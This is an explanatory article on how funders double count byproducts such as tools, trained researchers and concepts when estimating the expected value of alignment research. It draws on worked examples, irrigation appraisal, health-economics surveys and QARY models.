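# Double counting of byproducts in expected-value estimates of alignment research

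## What does it mean to count a research byproduct twice?

Counting a research byproduct twice means adding its value to an estimate of a project's worth that already includes it. Byproducts are the useful things a project leaves behind, such as software or trained people. The error matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because funders there sometimes back projects that will probably fail. What such a project would leave behind even if it failed can make up much of the case for funding it.

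An agenda is a research programme that pursues one approach to aligning AI systems. There are many agendas, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey in its series, sorts some 800 links into lists. A byproduct is something useful that an agenda produces besides progress toward its main goal, such as a tool, a trained researcher or a concept that other people can use.

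Whether an output is a byproduct depends on the research agenda's goal. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) describes researchers who use lightweight methods for looking inside AI models to build monitoring and control tools quickly. A working monitor is their goal, but it would be a byproduct for a group seeking a mathematical proof that some system is safe. An estimator who valued the first group's success and then added "useful monitoring tools" as a side benefit would count those tools twice.

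Byproducts are real, so leaving them out of an estimate is also a mistake. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, describes software, data and know-how as assets that can have effects beyond their original purpose. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a recent example. It had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its toolkit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that rapid progress in frontier AI had changed the path, and that the programme would focus on broadening the toolkit instead. According to a later programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the tools are to become open infrastructure, with applications shifting towards cybersecurity. The change was not a failure, since Dalrymple still believed in the programme's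 vision, but it suggests that a tool can keep its value after the plan for using it changes.

### Expected value and its two branches

The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *The Green Book* uses the same method to value benefits, but warns that estimating the probabilities is often difficult and subjective. That warning matters for a speculative agenda, which has few precedents from which to estimate a success rate.

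The simplest useful estimate of an agenda has two parts. The success branch covers the worlds in which the agenda reaches its goal, and the failure branch covers the worlds in which it does not. Write p for the probability of success. Write V for the value of the success world with everything in it, and B for the value of the byproducts if the agenda fails. Then

EV = pV + (1 − p)B.

V covers everything in the world where the agenda succeeds, including whatever its tool, researchers and concepts are worth there. B therefore has weight 1 − p, the probability of failure. Real projects also end in partial successes, and an estimator can add a branch for each. The probabilities must still sum to one, and each branch gets one value that covers everything in it.

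To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose one funder writes a single estimate covering two grants. The first grant, of $10M, pays for a research agenda. The second, of $2M, pays for field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them rather than funding a particular agenda. Both grants contribute to the same group of trained researchers. Value is measured in arbitrary "units", so only relative sizes matter.

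| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Probability that the agenda succeeds (p) | 2% |
| Value of the success world (V) | 1,000 units |
| Tool's value to others, if the agenda fails | 5 units |
| Trained researchers' value, if the agenda fails | 8 units |
| Concept's value, if the agenda fails | 3 units |

The success branch contributes 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. The failure branch has a probability of 98% and its byproducts are worth 5 + 8 + 3 = 16 units, so it contributes 0.98 × 16 = 15.68 units. The expected value is 35.68 units.

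The byproducts are worth only 16 units against 1,000 for success, but the failure branch supplies about 44% of the total because failure is so likely. A mistake about byproducts can therefore distort the estimate a good deal. The example also assumes that the three parts of the 16 units do not overlap, so the 5 units for the tool must cover only gains to outside users. If the 5 units and the 8 units both included the work that the trained researchers will do with the tool, B would contain a double count even before it was multiplied by a probability.

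### The with-and-without comparison

Double counting means adding the same benefit to a total more than once under different names. The different names make this hard to spot. For example, "a better tool", "faster research" and "a higher chance of success" look like three separate benefits but may describe one benefit at three stages.

Economists who appraise dams, roads and farms have a standard way through this. They compare the world with the project to the world without it. Suppose the estimate lists benefits b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ. The list counts everything once if

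b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = (value of the world with the project) − (value of the world without it).

Where outcomes are uncertain, both values on the right are expected values. If the list adds up to more than the difference, the estimator has either counted something twice or put too high a figure on an item. If it adds up to less, something is missing. The comparison alone does not show which entry is wrong, and two errors in opposite directions could cancel. It does establish the correct total, which gives people a common standard for arguing about individual entries.

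Comparing outcomes with and without the research also avoids the mistake of using the situation beforehand as the baseline. In *Thinking like an economist 24* (Pannell Discussions, 2007), the agricultural economist David Pannell argues that "without" is almost certainly not the same as "before", because markets and technology would have changed anyway. If a research field doubles in size during a five-year grant, a before-and-after comparison would credit the grant with the whole increase, while a with-and-without comparison would credit it only with the people who would not otherwise have joined.

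The world without the project is the harder one to estimate, because nobody will observe it if the project goes ahead. *The Green Book* uses "business as usual" as this baseline, meaning the outcome expected if current arrangements continue. In research, the baseline matters most for V. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, argued that a solvable problem will probably be solved eventually, so the main effect of extra work is to bring the solution forward. If another team would have reached the agenda's goal three years later, V should measure the value of having the solution three years earlier, which may be far less than the value of having it at all. In alignment, those three years could still be worth a great deal if powerful systems arrived during them. The 1,000 units in the example are also a difference between two worlds, measured against one in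 which the funder makes neither grant.

Byproducts need the same treatment. *The Green Book* tells appraisers to assume, in general, that a new job goes to someone who leaves another job. The researchers an agenda trains would likewise have done something else, perhaps something useful to alignment. The 8 units represent what they add beyond that. A tool that a commercial firm was about to release anyway would earn the agenda little credit, however many people used the agenda's version.

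One reasonable objection is that the world without the project can be too low a benchmark. Griffin (2008), in *Benchmarking in water project analysis*, argued that measuring water projects against a low benchmark can harm economic welfare, and proposed a more demanding one based on a second-best alternative. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Cost Benefit and Cost Effectiveness* partly addresses the problem by starting from an "improved" base situation, which includes small improvements available at very little cost. In the running example, if a cheap software contract could produce the same tool, a funder might well doubt that the tool's 5 units do much to justify a $10M agenda. The objection seems right about which projects to choose, but it doesn't change what double counting is. The listed benefits should still add up to the difference from whichever benchmark the estimator picks,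 and no more.

### Water, crops and land

Irrigation is the classic example, partly because it is easy to see the benefit change form. Water reaches a farm, the farm earns more from its crops, and buyers will then pay more for the land. *Economic and Financial Analysis*, a guideline on irrigation projects from Japan's development agency, JICA, defines the benefit as the difference between the situations with and without the project. Higher crop income and higher land prices both appear in that comparison, so people are tempted to add them.

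Harberger (2009), in *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, recalled a project report from India that double counted benefits and made other errors. It included the value of the water, the rise in land value, the rise in the value of the crops, and the wages of the extra workers. Harberger illustrated the problem with made-up figures for a typical farm. Without the project, the farm grows crops worth 1,000 a year and spends 700 on everything except land and water, which leaves 300. With the project, it grows crops worth 1,500 and spends 1,000, which leaves 500. The water is therefore worth 200 a year.

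A buyer who could collect an extra 200 every year, and who wanted a return of 10%, would pay 200 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000 more for the land. The 2,000 is the same 200 a year, expressed as a single sum. Putting all four claims from the Indian report on that footing gives the following:

| Claimed benefit | Amount in Harberger's example | As a single sum at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the water | 200 a year | 2,000 |
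| Higher land value | 2,000 once | 2,000 |
| Extra crops | 500 a year | 5,000 |
| Wages of extra workers | 180 a year | 1,800 |
| Total claimed | | 10,800 |
| Correct total | | 2,000 |

The claimed total is more than five times too high. The land value and the crop figure both count the value of the water again, and the crop figure also leaves out the 300 a year of extra costs needed to grow the crops. The wages are a cost of the project, although Harberger allowed that workers may sometimes gain more than they would have earned elsewhere, and that an analyst could count the difference.

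An analyst can split a benefit into parts as long as the parts add up to the whole. Harberger supposed that the irrigation authority charged farmers 80 a year for the water. The farmers would then keep only 120 of the 200, and land value would rise by 1,200 instead of 2,000. An analyst could correctly report both the 80 a year in charges and the 1,200 in land value, because they measure different parts of the benefit. Whether two related entries count the same benefit twice therefore depends on what each one measures.

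The Inter-American Development Bank names two standard forms of the error. The first is to value an intermediate good twice. An intermediate good is something people want for what it helps them produce, such as the water farmers use to grow crops. An analyst who values the water at what farmers would pay for it, and then adds the income they earn from it, has counted the water twice. The second is to count a benefit both as a stock (a single sum held at one time) and as a flow (a stream of benefits over the years). The bank's example is a road that shortens journeys and raises nearby property prices. The magazine Prospect uses a similar example and calls double counting "surprisingly difficult to avoid". It says land values rise because journeys improve, so a project's backers can claim only one of the two benefits. The bank is slightly more careful, and says that property values include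 the travel benefit "to a large extent". If the overlap is only partial, removing a whole entry would also remove some real value.

Pannell Discussions' *Can you count land values?* (2004) explains the stock-and-flow case by showing why a farmer can't collect both benefits for the same years. The farmer must sell the land to realise the higher price, and after the sale someone else collects the harvests. The column does allow counting the extra harvests for 20 years and then the extra land value in year 21, discounted to the present, because the two entries cover different years. Pannell still recommended leaving land values out and extending the forecast of harvests, since the best way to estimate the year-21 price would be to forecast the later harvests anyway.

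Research byproducts come in both forms. A tool that researchers use to reach the agenda's goal is an intermediate good, like the water. A trained researcher is like the land, because the training is worth what the person will later do with it. An estimate that adds the value of the training to the value of all the resulting research counts the same value twice, once as a stock and once as a flow. As with the land, an estimator could avoid this by counting five years of the person's research directly and then giving one figure for the rest of the career.

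Double counting matters even when the inputs are guesses. Harberger's table gives the 200 a range of plus or minus 420, because errors accumulate when one subtracts one uncertain budget from another, and figures for alignment research are surely no better. But a guess may be too high or too low, while counting a positive benefit twice always raises the total.

### Two things that resemble double counting

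When one byproduct helps several distinct users, it is correct to add up their gains. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a method that sums benefits across all the individuals who count for the purposes of the appraisal. Suppose the tool's 5 units consist of 2 for a university group, 2 for a company and 1 for a government testing body. Without the tool, each of the three would lose its own gain, so all 5 units are part of the difference the tool makes. An estimator who counted only the largest gain, to avoid double counting, would leave out 3 units of real value.

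This works for software and concepts because one group's use of them takes nothing from another's. It works less well for people. Three organisations may all want to hire the same researcher, but they have to share the researcher's time, so the estimator has to divide that time among them before adding up the gains. The users' gains must also be separate. If the company profits only by building on results that the university group obtained with the tool, and the estimator has already valued those results by their worth to the company, then the two gains are the same gain measured at two stages, as with the water and the crops.

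The other case that resembles double counting arises between organisations. Suppose that one funder pays to develop the tool and another pays to maintain it, and that it would be useless without either. Each can truthfully report that 5 units of value would not exist without its money. Neither report contains a double count, because each includes the benefit only once. The error occurs when someone adds the two reports together and concludes that the funders produced 10 units. Where people need shares that sum to the whole, they can use a division such as the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's added value over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. In the running example, both grants belong to one funder and enter one total, so crediting each grant with the full benefit would count it twice.

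### The naive total

A less careful estimator arrives at 59 units for the same two grants instead of 35.68. They add the byproducts in every world, including the worlds where V already contains them, and count the researchers and the concept a second time under other headings. Each entry looks reasonable on its own, because the agenda and the field-building grant both train people, and the concept would help the agenda succeed.

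The naive total is 23.32 units too high, or about 65% above the correct total. Both calculations use the same grants, probability of success and byproducts, and the two grants together make the same difference to the world in each. The next sections explain the gap, starting with the tool.

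## When is a tool's value already included in the value of success?

The success branch of an estimate, pV, already includes a tool's value if p and V are estimated for an agenda that has the tool, as they usually are. An expert who gives an agenda a 2% chance of success is presumably picturing it as it will run, with its own software. In that case, p includes any help the tool gives the team in reaching its goal, and V includes anything the tool is worth to other people once the team has succeeded. The estimator only needs to add what the tool is worth to other people in the worlds where the agenda fails.

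### Where each kind of value belongs

Interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, depends on shared software such as TransformerLens, an open-source library that the researcher Neel Nanda originally developed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls it a key practical tool. Most machine-learning software is better suited to training models than to examining trained ones. With TransformerLens, a researcher can record the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer, change or remove some of them while the model runs, and see how the output differs.

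Suppose the agenda in the running example produces a library of this kind, which helps the agenda's own team test ideas faster and raises its chance of success from 1.5% to 2%. The resulting gain is the library's pathway value. The library also has an outside value, which is its worth to everyone else. This outside value can differ between the worlds where the agenda succeeds and the worlds where it fails.

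| What the tool does | Term that holds the value | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the agenda's own chance of success | p, in pV | 5 of the 20 units |
| Helps others if the agenda succeeds | V, in pV | Part of the 1,000 units |
| Helps others if the agenda fails | B, in (1 − p)B | 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 units |

Outside value can be substantial when a tool suits many kinds of work. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing large language models. Its documentation lists ready-made components for writing prompts, letting a model use tools, running long conversations and having one model grade another's answers. When the institute released more of the software behind its evaluations in June 2026, Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, wrote in the announcement that many organisations had adopted the framework and hundreds of users had contributed to it. This is good evidence of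 outside use, although it comes from the maker and doesn't show how much worse off the users would be without Inspect.

The reason an agenda fails also affects what its tools are worth afterwards. If a team built something like Inspect to test its own safety method, and the method did not work, other people could still use the software to test their models. An interpretability library might be less useful, because the agenda could fail precisely because looking inside models reveals little of use, and then few people would want the library. The 5 units in the example are an average over all the ways of failing, so the library could be worth 10 units in half of the failure worlds and nothing in the other half.

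Success could raise or lower the library's value to outsiders. Rival teams might stop needing it because the problem they were working on had been solved, or every AI developer might start using it because the solution depended on it. In both cases, V already includes the change.

### Branch overlap

If V already covers the tool's outside value, the estimate should add that value only for the case where the agenda fails, even though the tool will exist either way. Adding it in full is an error called branch overlap. The estimator writes pV + B instead of pV + (1 − p)B, which overstates the total by pB, the byproducts' value in the failure world multiplied by the probability of success. For the tool alone, the error is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 units. For all three byproducts, it is 0.02 × 16 = 0.32 units of the 23.32-unit gap between the naive and correct totals.

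The error is pB even if the tool would be worth much more or much less than B to others in the success world. V already includes the tool's value in that world, so adding B there overcounts by the full B.

Adding a byproduct's value in every world is correct if V excludes it. Suppose the tool is worth 5 units to others whether or not the research succeeds, and V is 995 units, excluding this benefit. Ignoring the other byproducts, adding the tool everywhere gives 0.02 × 995 + 5 = 24.9 units. If V instead includes the benefit, V is 1,000 units and the tool is added only when the research fails, which gives 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 5 = 24.9 units again. Someone checking an estimate therefore needs to know what V covers, because the formula alone doesn't show whether the tool was counted twice.

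### Pathway overlap

The more expensive mistake concerns the agenda's own use of the tool. Write p₀ for the chance of success without the tool. The expected value of success would be p₀V without it and is pV with it, so the tool's pathway value is

(p − p₀)V = (0.02 − 0.015) × 1,000 = 5 units.

Those 5 units are the difference between 15 and 20. An estimate that lists "expected value of success: 20" and, further down, "the tool makes success more likely: 5" has counted them twice. This is pathway overlap, and it raises the total from 35.68 to 40.68 units. (The tool's outside value if the agenda fails is also 5 units, but that is a coincidence and the two figures measure different things.)

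Pathway overlap is the same error as adding the value of irrigation water to the value of the crops it helps grow. It may be harder to notice in research because the two entries can come from different people. A forecaster may supply the 2%, assuming the team will have good software, while an engineer supplies the 5 units based on how much the software helps, and each figure can be correct on its own.

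The error grows with the tool's importance to the agenda. In the example, it equals a quarter of the success branch. If the agenda had no chance without the tool, p₀ would be zero and the pathway value would be the full 20 units, so adding it would double the value of success. A second indispensable tool would also have a pathway value of 20 units, and an estimate that added both would put the value of success at 60. Each pathway value is correct by itself, since removing either tool would lose all 20 units, but these are the same 20 units already included in the success branch.

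Few tools are likely to be indispensable in this sense. An agenda may be unable to succeed without some way of recording a model's activations, but that does not make p₀ zero for any particular library, because the team could have written another later or borrowed someone else's. Cotton-Barratt's argument about solvable problems applies to tools too, so much of a tool's effect may be to save time. The right p₀ is the chance of success if the team has to find an alternative to the tool.

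None of this makes pathway value useless. A funder deciding whether the agenda should spend part of its grant on the tool needs to know the difference the tool makes, and pathway value is about half of it here. Assume again that the tool is worth 5 units to others in either branch. Without it, success would be worth 995 units and would have a 1.5% chance, and the remaining byproducts would be worth 11 units if the agenda failed. The expected value would be

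0.015 × 995 + 0.985 × 11 = 25.76 units.

The tool therefore adds 35.68 − 25.76 = 9.92 units. That is slightly less than the 10 units from adding its pathway value (5) and outside value (5), because the tool turns half a percent of worlds from failures into successes, and in those worlds V replaces the 16 units of byproducts. The 9.92 units are the right figure to compare with the cost of building the tool, but they can't be added to the 35.68, which already includes them.

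### What an expert's figure already contains

These derivations assume that the estimator knows what p and V mean, but an expert may say "about 2%" without mentioning the tool. If the expert assumed the tool would be available, adding its pathway value counts the tool twice. Leaving that value out underestimates the total if the expert was picturing the agenda without the tool.

In the running example, knowing whether p allows for the tool matters much more than knowing whether V includes the byproducts. If V left out all the byproducts, and they were worth 16 units in the success world too, the estimate would be too low by 0.02 × 16 = 0.32 units. Misunderstanding whether p allows for the tool would change the estimate by about 5 units.

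Health economists have studied a similar problem. To compare treatments, they ask people to value various states of ill health. Illness also stops people from working, and an analyst may want to count that loss as a separate cost. *The impact of losses in income due to ill health* (Tilling, Krol and colleagues, 2009) describes how the "Washington Panel", which published recommendations on cost-effectiveness studies in 1996, objected to this. The panel assumed, without evidence at the time, that people already think about lost income when they value a state of ill health, so adding lost productivity as a cost would count it twice.

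*In or Out?*, a review of the evidence by Tilling, Krol and colleagues, pointed out that if people do include lost income, and it changes their answers, studies that added productivity costs may have double counted them. If people don't include it, studies that left those costs out have missed a large loss to society.

Researchers tested the assumption by asking people to value health states without mentioning income, then asking whether they had thought about income. Many of the studies used a time trade-off, in which people choose between ten years in poor health and a shorter time in full health. Someone who considers six healthy years as good as ten in the poor state gives that state a value of 0.6. Other studies asked people to mark each state on a scale. The 2009 paper by Tilling and colleagues summarises seven earlier studies that asked the follow-up question and adds a new Dutch survey,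 shown in the last row below.

| Who answered | What they valued | Share who had considered income unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| 831 US patients | Blindness and back pain | Under 25% |
| 20 Swiss health professionals | Multiple sclerosis | 40% |
| 185 members of the Dutch public | General health states | 36% |
| 75 members of the Dutch public | General health states | 31% |
| 200 Swedish students | General health states | 4% of those not told about income |
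| 181 patients and members of the public | Visual impairment | 38% |
| 210 members of the Dutch public | General health states | 64% |
| 321 members of the Dutch public | General health states | 49% |

The share of people who included lost income ranges from 4% to 64% across studies, and differences in method do not obviously explain the spread. The studies that found 36% and 64% both asked the Dutch public about general health states, and the second was designed to repeat the first using a time trade-off instead of a scale. An analyst would have been wrong to assume either that everyone includes lost income or that nobody does.

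The Dutch survey of 321 people also checked whether thinking about income changed the answers. The researchers set aside 80 people who had refused to give up any time in any of the 14 exercises, since many of them may have been clicking through. Of the 241 who remained, 102 said they had considered income and 139 said they had not. If the values included lost income, the 102 who considered it should have given lower ones. They did so for only one of the four health states, by 0.01. For the worst state, their average was higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.65 for the others.

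The researchers then reversed the instructions, telling the 102 people to ignore income and the 139 to take it into account. The averages moved in the expected directions, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. Afterwards the people told to include income gave clearly lower values than those told to ignore it, with a gap of 0.10 for the worst state. Most of that gap was not an effect of the new instruction, since 0.07 of it had been there before and people had sorted themselves into the two groups by their earlier answers. The published version, *Does the EQ-5D Reflect Lost Earnings?* (Tilling, Krol and colleagues, 2012), found that the instructions had inconsistent effects on individuals.

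Specific amounts had a more noticeable effect. In another exercise, the researchers told people, at random, that the illness would cut their income by 20%, 40% or 60%. Average values were lower for larger losses in every state, falling by 0.06 to 0.12 between the 20% and 60% losses. With only about 80 people in each group, most individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

Studies from other countries also suggest that a general instruction does little. In *Do individuals consider expected income when valuing health states?*, Davidson and Levin told one group of Swedish students to consider their expected income and said nothing about income to another. Only 40% of the instructed group believed the instruction had affected their answers. The results did suggest lower values for states that people usually expect to reduce income, and they concluded that analysts should count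 lost productivity separately. *Do the Washington Panel recommendations hold for Europe* cites a Japanese study by Shiroiwa and colleagues, who found that different instructions changed the values by at most 0.05 and judged the risk of double counting to be negligible.

The most useful finding for estimating an agenda's value is that people can consider something without including it in their number. People in the Dutch survey who had insurance against loss of income were more likely to say they had considered income, perhaps because they had thought about it and decided they would lose little. An expert could similarly consider a tool and decide that it makes no difference to p. Asking experts afterwards whether they "included the tool" is therefore a weak check. It seems better to ask for the probability both with and without the tool, or to state in written instructions what each figure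 should cover. If an expert answers 2% with the tool and 1.5% without it, the 2% clearly includes the tool's effect.

The parallel with health has limits. The respondents were mostly patients, students and members of the public answering questions about imaginary illnesses, whereas a forecaster who specialises in alignment may have an explicit list of what the agenda needs to succeed, and could say whether the tool is on it. The small effects in the health studies are no reason to expect small effects on p, because lost income may be a small part of what makes illness bad, especially in a country with generous social insurance, while a tool may be central to an agenda. Surveys can average over hundreds of people, some of whom include income and some of whom don't, but an estimate of an agenda may depend on two or three experts, so a single misunderstanding could shift it considerably.

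Even people who include lost income may include only part of what the analyst wants to count. Insurance protects them from some of the loss, but society still loses their work. Similarly, an expert's figure for V could cover the gains to the research groups the expert knows but leave out everyone else who would use the tool. The overlap would then be partial, and deleting all of the tool's outside value from the estimate would undercount the benefits.

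### The cost of a replacement

The outside value of a tool is also at most what it would cost its users to replace it. Without the tool, a sensible user would either forgo the benefit or pay for a substitute, whichever left them better off. Each user's loss is therefore the smaller of the benefit and the full cost of a replacement, including any delay.

The tool's 5 units come from three outside users: a university group that gains 2, a company that gains 2 and a government testing body that gains 1. Suppose a substitute would cost 1.5 units to build. Without the tool, if each user had to build its own substitute, the university group and the company would do so and lose 1.5 each, while the testing body would do without and lose 1, so the tool's outside value would be 4 units. If the three could share one substitute, they would together lose at most 1.5 units. Sharing is quite likely for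 open-source research software, so multiplying the replacement cost by the number of users would often be a mistake.

This reasoning underlies the avoided-cost method, which values a free tool by what its users would otherwise have paid for an equivalent. *Exploring Cost-Benefit Analysis of Research, Development and Innovation Infrastructures* (Florio, Forte and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the ways to value knowledge that passes from a research facility to outsiders, and economists have used it to value CERN's ROOT and GEANT4 software. The method overstates a tool's value if its users would have gone without an equivalent rather than paid for one.

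Interpretability researchers already have imperfect substitutes for TransformerLens. *Interpreto* (2025) lists four tools for reading or changing a model's activations, including TransformerLens and NNsight. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains that TransformerLens offers the same interface for every model, but each new design must be adapted by hand, which can introduce small numerical differences from the original. NNsight runs the original model exactly but lacks a standard interface. Dumas's own library, nnterp, is a lightweight layer on top of NNsight that adds one for more than 50 model variants. If TransformerLens disappeared, its users would lose some convenience and time, but they could still do the research.

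A better comparison, however, is with a world where the tool never existed, rather than one where it is deleted tomorrow. Some of its rivals might not exist in that world either. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for models that process images and video, describes its interface as similar to that of TransformerLens. Its developers might have arrived at the same design anyway. If not, Prisma is one of TransformerLens's benefits, and an estimator who cites it as proof that TransformerLens is replaceable is wrongly counting it against the library.

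Users may also have a substitute of their own, which a count of the organisations using a tool would not show. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, had an internal testing framework before it moved to Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists disadvantages of the change, including less control over design decisions and a tool less specific to Apollo's needs. Apollo also wanted to support open-source tools that others could use. The value of Inspect to Apollo is what it adds over the earlier framework, and that could be far less than the value of having a framework at all.

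### Cheap software lowers the limit

The cost of replacing software fell sharply in 2026, as AI agents began to rewrite large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked on it at a time, under Sumner's supervision, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests after 11 days. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

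GitHub similarly used AI to rewrite in Rust the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the project covered more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, in 128 separate batches of changes. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before AI agents. Toub estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two, in a passage quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026). Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that the project took around $120,000 of AI usage and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Those figures leave out the labour of Toub's teammates, who, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), reviewed the work and built the parts that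 connect the program to other software.

AI usage cost about 31 cents per line for Bun and 15 cents per line for Copilot. At those rates, a research library of 20,000 lines would cost between $3,000 and $6,200, plus the time of whoever supervised the work. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with a $10M agenda.

The true cost would probably be higher. Both projects translated a program that already existed, and Engineer's Codex argues that this suits AI agents because the old program serves as a specification. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, and the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. If the research library had never existed, there would be no old version to copy and no tests to pass. Someone would have to work out what the library should do, which may have been the hard part originally. Both accounts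 also come from people with some interest in the result, since Sumner works at Anthropic and GitHub sells Copilot.

Research software has to be trustworthy as well. A small numerical error in an interpretability library might not crash anything, but it could lead a researcher to a false conclusion about a model. Dumas therefore includes validation tests with nnterp so that users can check it against their own models. A replacement would also have to work with whatever other people had built around the original. For example, *eDIF* (2025) describes a European computing cluster for interpretability research designed to work with NNsight. An AI agent could perhaps rewrite NNsight in a week, but the cluster's users would gain nothing from a version that did not run on it.

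Sumner's account also shows the danger of measuring value by the old cost of labour. At $250,000 each, three engineers for a year might cost $750,000. That does not make the AI rewrite worth $750,000, because Sumner says the team would never have done it by hand. The realistic alternative was to keep the old program and go on fixing its bugs. An estimator who values a free research tool at what it would have cost to write in 2023 could make the same mistake, since users might not have paid that price then and would not need to pay it now.

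Making a tool easier to replace affects the two kinds of value differently. Suppose it reduces the tool's outside value in the failure worlds from 5 units to 1. The failure branch loses 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 units, and the expected value of the two grants falls from 35.68 to 31.76. Now suppose the agenda's own team could also rebuild the tool quickly, which raises p₀ from 1.5% to 1.9%. The pathway value falls from 5 units to 1, but the expected value of success is still 20 units, because the team has the tool and still has a 2% chance of success. An estimator who had wrongly added the pathway value would see the total fall by another 4 units, although the agenda's prospects had not changed.

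## When is the same researcher credited to two budgets?

Funders credit the same researcher to two budgets when one budget pays for the researcher's training, another pays for the work that follows, and the funders count all of the resulting research as a benefit of each. Both claims can be true, but a total that includes both counts the research twice.

### One career, several entries

Suppose that Lena, a researcher, belongs to the group in the running example. She leaves a software job for a year of training, which the $2M field-building grant pays for. She then works on the agenda for three years, paid from the $10M grant. After that, she spends six years at a government body that tests AI models.

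An estimator could count the researcher's work as a result of the training programme, as part of the agenda's chance of success, or on a separate line called "talent".

| Part of Lena's career | Who pays | Where its value belongs | Where it may appear again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, year 1 | Field-building grant | In the research she does later | As "one trained researcher" |
| Agenda work, years 2–4 | Agenda grant | In p, as far as it helps the agenda succeed | In the programme's results and on the "talent" line |
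| Testing work, years 5–10, if the agenda fails | Government body | In the 8 units for researchers | In the results of both grants |
| Testing work, years 5–10, if the agenda succeeds | Government body | In V | On a "talent" line that covers every world |

The expert's 2% presumably allows for competent staff as well as the tool, so Lena's three years on the agenda are already included in p. If the agenda would have only a 1.8% chance without the programme's graduates, those graduates account for 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 of the 20 units in the success branch. Adding those 2 units again on a "talent" line would be pathway overlap, as with the tool.

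The naive estimator makes a larger mistake with the six years of testing. They enter 8 units for the people the agenda trains on the job and another 8 for the people the field-building grant trains. These are the same researchers, so the total is 8 units too high, which is about a third of the 23.32-unit gap between the naive and correct totals.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Several organisations have tried to measure what training programmes produce, and people estimating an agenda's value may be tempted to copy in those figures. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published models it had commissioned to compare ways of bringing people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the student version, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

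One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how well AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this. The modellers counted an hour of a professor's research as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's or an engineer's as a tenth of one. For each participant,

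QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) q(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years.

Here s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is the person's ability. Inside the integral, h is the amount of research labour, r the relevance of the topic, q productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount for later research, and k the probability that the person is still working in AI. The benefit of a programme is the participants' QARYs with it minus their QARYs without it. Dividing this benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives its cost-effectiveness.

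In the modellers' simple starting case, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The programme leads them to choose adversarial robustness instead of topics with no relevance to safety. Without discounts, each student produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. The ten produce 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1M.

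The full model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of research that starts eight years from now is worth about 0.17 of one that starts today. The modellers chose this discount because new research topics often grow exponentially, which gives early researchers an outsized influence. They acknowledged that others disagree, since the most useful safety work may need more advanced AI models to study. The last stage of the model, which added this discount along with changes in productivity and the chance of leaving the field, cut the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 QARYs per $1M to 340.

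| Spending | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Pay for one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Pay for one research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

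Some readers asked how the person in the last row could do 84 years of research in a year. The modellers had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That makes 100 QARYs, which the discount and a small productivity adjustment reduce to 84. QARYs are therefore very different from calendar years, and they depend heavily on someone's opinion of which topics matter. The modellers described most of their assumptions as first-pass guesses, and noted that two plausible views about relevance could give results that differ a thousandfold.

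Subtracting the case without the programme is the same with-and-without comparison. It stops an estimator from crediting the programme with research its students would have done anyway, but the result can still overlap with an agenda's estimate. Suppose the programme adds nine QARYs through Lena, one for each year of her work after training. She spends three of those years on the agenda, and the 2% already includes those years' contribution to its success. Only the six years of testing belong in the byproducts, and only if the agenda fails. An estimator who converted all nine QARYs into units and added them to the expected value would count both the agenda's success and the labour that helps bring it about.

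The relevance weight can cause a further double count. If CAIS considered the agenda's topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, Lena's three years on it would count as 30 QARYs. An estimator might then give each of those QARYs a high value because the agenda is important. This would count the agenda's importance twice, in the number of QARYs and in the value of each.

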